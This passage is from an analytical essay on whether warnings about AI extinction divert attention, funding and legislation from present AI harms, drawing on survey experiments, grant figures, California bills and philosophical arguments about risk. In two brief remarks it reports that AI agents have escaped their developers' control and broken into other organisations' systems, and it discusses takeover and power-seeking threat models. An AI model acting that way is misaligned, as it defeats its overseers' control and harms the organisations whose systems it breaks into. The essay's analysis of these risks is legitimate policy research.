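Participants in the three main groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential threats, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between the main groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

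The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
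| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm and mostly did not make them less worried about immediate harm. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would be expected to look significant at the 5% level even if the headlines had no effect. A simple average of the two results for impact is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. The experiments therefore make a large distraction effect unlikely but can't exclude a small one.

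Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to.

These results are good evidence of how a few headlines affect opinions shortly afterwards, but weaker evidence of how years of news coverage do. In the main questions, participants gave separate ratings, so they could express great concern about everything, whereas an editor with one front page or a minister with one bill has to choose. The participants also weren't the funders and officials whom critics most suspect of being distracted, and none of them lived in the global South.

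Swoboda and colleagues also cite similar evidence from Google, where searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after extinction warnings became prominent in spring 2023. Interest in AI as a whole was growing too, so the rise doesn't show what would have happened without the warnings.

### Money and researchers

Funders, unlike survey participants, have to choose between distant risks and present harms. Harding argues in *Beware the Squirrel* that independent research on AI ethics and safety depends on philanthropy and government because companies spend far more on building AI than on checking it. If funders become convinced that long-term risk matters most, other research may lose one of its few sources of support. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus.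 The organisation also says the movements behind such work receive "outsized resources".

Some early evidence suggests that groups working on present harms did not lose funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $110,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms.

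But growth in grants doesn't rule out diversion, because grants might have grown even faster without the competition. Pierson pointed out to Thorstad that universities advertise many jobs in AI ethics that have nothing to do with extinction. Thorstad agreed, and said that Vanderbilt had hired him for such work, but he replied that the existence of both kinds of work doesn't show whether one holds back the other.

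The best way to find out is to ask where the money for distant risks would otherwise have gone. Haimes estimates that AI safety received about $180 million in 2024, of which about $136 million came from Open Philanthropy, the main funder connected to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave just over twice as much to global health. If it had spent nothing on AI safety, the money might well have gone to global health rather than to research on biased algorithms. In that case, AI safety funding came mostly at the expense of people at risk of malaria rather than people at risk from present-day AI.

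Thorstad makes this broader complaint too, telling Haimes that effective altruists had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from charities that can save a life for about $5,000. "Billions" seems too high given Haimes's total for 2024. Even so, at $5,000 a life, $136 million would save about 27,000 people, if the charities could absorb that much extra money at the same cost.

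The figure of 27,000 lives is about one in 300,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, so the AI safety grants would save more lives on average if they lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 300,000. Thorstad is reluctant to estimate existential risk but has suggested a figure roughly a hundred times lower than the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six. If the risk of extinction from AI were one in 600, a year's grants would have to remove only about 0.2% of that risk to save more lives. A sceptic about the size of the risk could therefore still support the grants. Thorstad doesn't, partly because he thinks the projects achieve little and sometimes do harm. The effect of safety work is the hardest part of the calculation to check.

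### Legislation

In his interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad cited a failed California bill on catastrophic risk and said that deepfake pornography, AI-assisted fraud and military AI had gone without the regulation they needed. The bill was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The record in California doesn't fit this account well. Newsom also signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content that year, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, so any backlash did not stop him from approving laws on present harms. One of his reasons for the veto was that a law about the largest models would overlook dangers from smaller, specialised ones.

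Lawmakers continued to address both kinds of harm. In 2025 California adopted SB 53, its law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and a separate law requiring companion chatbot operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. That year, the US Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

Swoboda and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. While the order was in force, it was decent evidence that a government could attend to both distant risks and present harms, but it did not show that protections against present harms were secure.

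Some official bodies have narrowed their remit in the way critics feared. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with extreme dangers. Britain's AI institute and the *International AI Safety Report* both later dropped bias as a topic. It is less clear that worry about extinction caused these changes, since a government that dislikes regulating bias might have made the same change anyway.

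Researchers could test the backlash theory properly by comparing legislatures that debated catastrophic-risk bills with similar ones that didn't, and counting how many bills on deepfakes, discrimination or privacy each passed before and after the debates.

### Results that nobody can check

The claim about accountability doesn't depend on whether attention is limited. Even with unlimited money, people working to prevent extinction may never find out that they have failed, whereas people working on present harms can.

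Suppose an AI hiring tool recommends 30% of men and 25% of equally qualified women. An auditor who submits about 1,250 applications from each group has an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and can repeat the test after the company changes the tool. If safety work lowered the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe from 1.5% to 1.2%, researchers counting catastrophes would need about 23,000 years with the work and another 23,000 without it to have the same chance of detecting the reduction.

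Weak feedback affects how people behave as well as what they know. A charity that hands out ineffective medicine will eventually see the failure in the death rate. A research group with a mistaken theory of how AI could take over might keep its funding for decades, because each year without a catastrophe is compatible with its theory and with every rival theory. Predictions of catastrophe are very hard to refute when they have no date. Thorstad complains that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI risk, once warned that tiny self-replicating machines would kill everyone unless someone built superintelligent AI, and later warned that the AI itself would kill everyone.

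Very large estimates of the stakes make this worse, since even a minute reduction in risk can then outweigh any measurable benefit. In one calculation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, which amounts to about 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives on average.

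Thorstad objects that this is a reduction in the risk over the entire billion years, or 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even that tiny chance of lasting so long, the risk r in each century would have to satisfy:

(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10⁻⁸, which means r ≤ about 2 in a million

Many people who worry about extinction put the risk this century at more than one in ten. If later centuries were just as dangerous, humanity would survive only about nine more centuries on average, so preventing extinction in this one would be worth far less than Bostrom's figure suggests. The danger may instead fall permanently once humanity gets through the present period, but nobody alive will be able to check that claim either. The comparison with malaria charities above avoids this problem by counting only people alive today.

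Thorstad also describes a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable". As researchers showed that asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war were unlikely to kill everyone, believers in high existential risk put more weight on dangers that are harder to study. Suppose someone thinks that each of five dangers has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, for a total of nearly 10%. If evidence then rules out four of them, the total should fall to 2%. It would stay near 10% only with separate evidence that something was going to cause extinction.

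This is a good objection to anyone who starts from a high total and looks for a cause. It is weaker against the case for worrying about AI, which has its own evidence: AI agents have already escaped their developers' control and broken into other organisations' systems. That evidence is still about small events. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that leading arguments don't establish that AI agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. An agent may find power useful without wanting it at any cost, just as most people who would like more money don't rob banks. He thinks the level of political interest in the risk calls for an equally strong argument.

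In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss a risk. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He cites the engineers who warned that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died. For a technology that could kill everyone, he suggests accepting a risk no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one in 10 million. He criticises *Nature* for dismissing experts' concerns without being nearly certain enough to meet that standard.

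Price's principle is a sound reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on it. It could also justify worrying about almost anything, if someone claims the disaster would be large enough. Price answers that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. Thorstad thinks those estimates are mostly noise because they vary so widely. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* also rejects them as a basis for policy, although it acknowledges that concrete evidence may come too late.

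One way to use an unreliable estimate without either trusting it or ignoring it is to pull it towards the average for similar projects:

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average

A project's adjusted estimate is w times its own estimate plus (1 − w) times the average for all projects, where w is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how reliable the project's estimate is. Suppose an average project prevents 100 units of harm. A well-tested project against present harms has an estimate of 300 and a reliability of 0.9, so its adjusted estimate is 280. A speculative project against a catastrophe has an estimate of 5,000. If its reliability is 0.05, its adjusted estimate is 345 and it should get the money. If its reliability is 0.02, its adjusted estimate is 198 and the well-tested project should get the money instead. The choice depends on whether the speculative project's reliability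 is above or below about 0.037, and nobody can measure it that precisely.

A funder could avoid this difficulty by paying only for work with measurable results. In the example, that would mean setting w to zero for every speculative project, which is as much of a guess as any other value. This rule would also hurt many causes that critics care about. Gwagwa and Mollema worry that AI will push aside local ways of understanding the world, which no one has measured. Damage to democracy or to people's ability to think for themselves is also hard to measure. Work on fraud and biased hiring would be funded ahead of work on these harms, as well as ahead of work on extinction.

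Even without a final test, researchers should still run intermediate ones. They can test a model with and without a safety method, and say in advance which result would make them abandon the method. They can also make forecasts about AI progress that others can score within a few years. Thorstad points out that governments and oil companies planning 50 years ahead often use scenarios instead of precise probabilities, and look for policies that would work tolerably well in most of them. Using scenarios makes it easier to hold planners to account, because others can at least check whether they prepared for the ones they described.

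### Work that serves both

Some safety work reduces both present and future harms. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing current problems with AI could help prevent extinction threats. Incident reporting, outside audits and whistleblower protection are plausible examples, because they make it easier to discover any danger in a company's system. Rules and institutions also tend to last, so a regulator set up for today's models may later have to deal with much more capable ones.

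The overlap between reducing distant risks and reducing present harms varies by measure. Screening orders for synthetic DNA does nothing for someone refused a loan by a biased algorithm. Conversely, Swoboda and colleagues write that removing toxic and biased text from training data may help with present harms, but some accounts of existential risk imply that it would do nothing about an AI takeover.

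Present harms might also grow into a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risks, such as a sudden takeover by a very capable system, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. If she is right, some work on disinformation or surveillance is also work on existential risk.

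*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a study in which online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after the introduction of ChatGPT. The paper suggests that if AI replaces enough workers, people could lose some of the influence that comes from society's need for their labour, and find it harder to control what happens through voting or spending. This loss of control is a hypothesis about where the measurable fall in job posts might lead.

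Gradual harm is easier to study than a sudden takeover, but it is easy to miss. If people's influence over important decisions shrank by 2% a year, it would halve in about 35 years. A yearly survey with a three-point margin of error could miss each year's change, although ten years of surveys would probably reveal the decline. Researchers need to choose their measures early and keep them unchanged, or they won't have a baseline.

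The word "distant" has also become much less apt since 2023. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It asked whether signatories of the extinction statement believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, it said, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. That was a fair challenge to companies that issued warnings and carried on as before. By November 2026, however, Anthropic had announced that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

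This is far from the runaway growth that Thorstad has argued against, in which AI quickly becomes vastly more intelligent than people. But it weakens the argument that such risks can wait. Agents acting outside their developers' control are already a problem, even though they haven't caused a catastrophe. The two sides still disagree largely about how likely the worst outcomes are, which the timing of these risks doesn't settle.

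### Where trade-offs remain

Even if extinction warnings have distracted few people from present harms so far, some choices still involve a trade-off. An evaluator who spends a week testing whether a model can help make a virus can't spend that week testing how it treats job applicants. Safety indexes that leave out bias and privacy give companies less reason to work on them. SB 53 requires companies to report dangerous loss of control, but it doesn't require them to report every deepfake or discriminatory decision.

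Restrictions on powerful models create a harder conflict. People worried about biological attacks may want to keep the most capable models closed, because safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. Yet Gwagwa and Mollema point out that many people outside rich countries can't afford to build their own models and may have to accept the cultural assumptions of foreign ones. They could at least adapt an open-weight model to their own languages and needs. Hazra and colleagues also argue that closed development helps a few companies monopolise innovation. A rule against releasing the weights of the most capable models could therefore reduce everyone's risk of catastrophe while deepening a present disadvantage for the countries with the least say in writing the rule.
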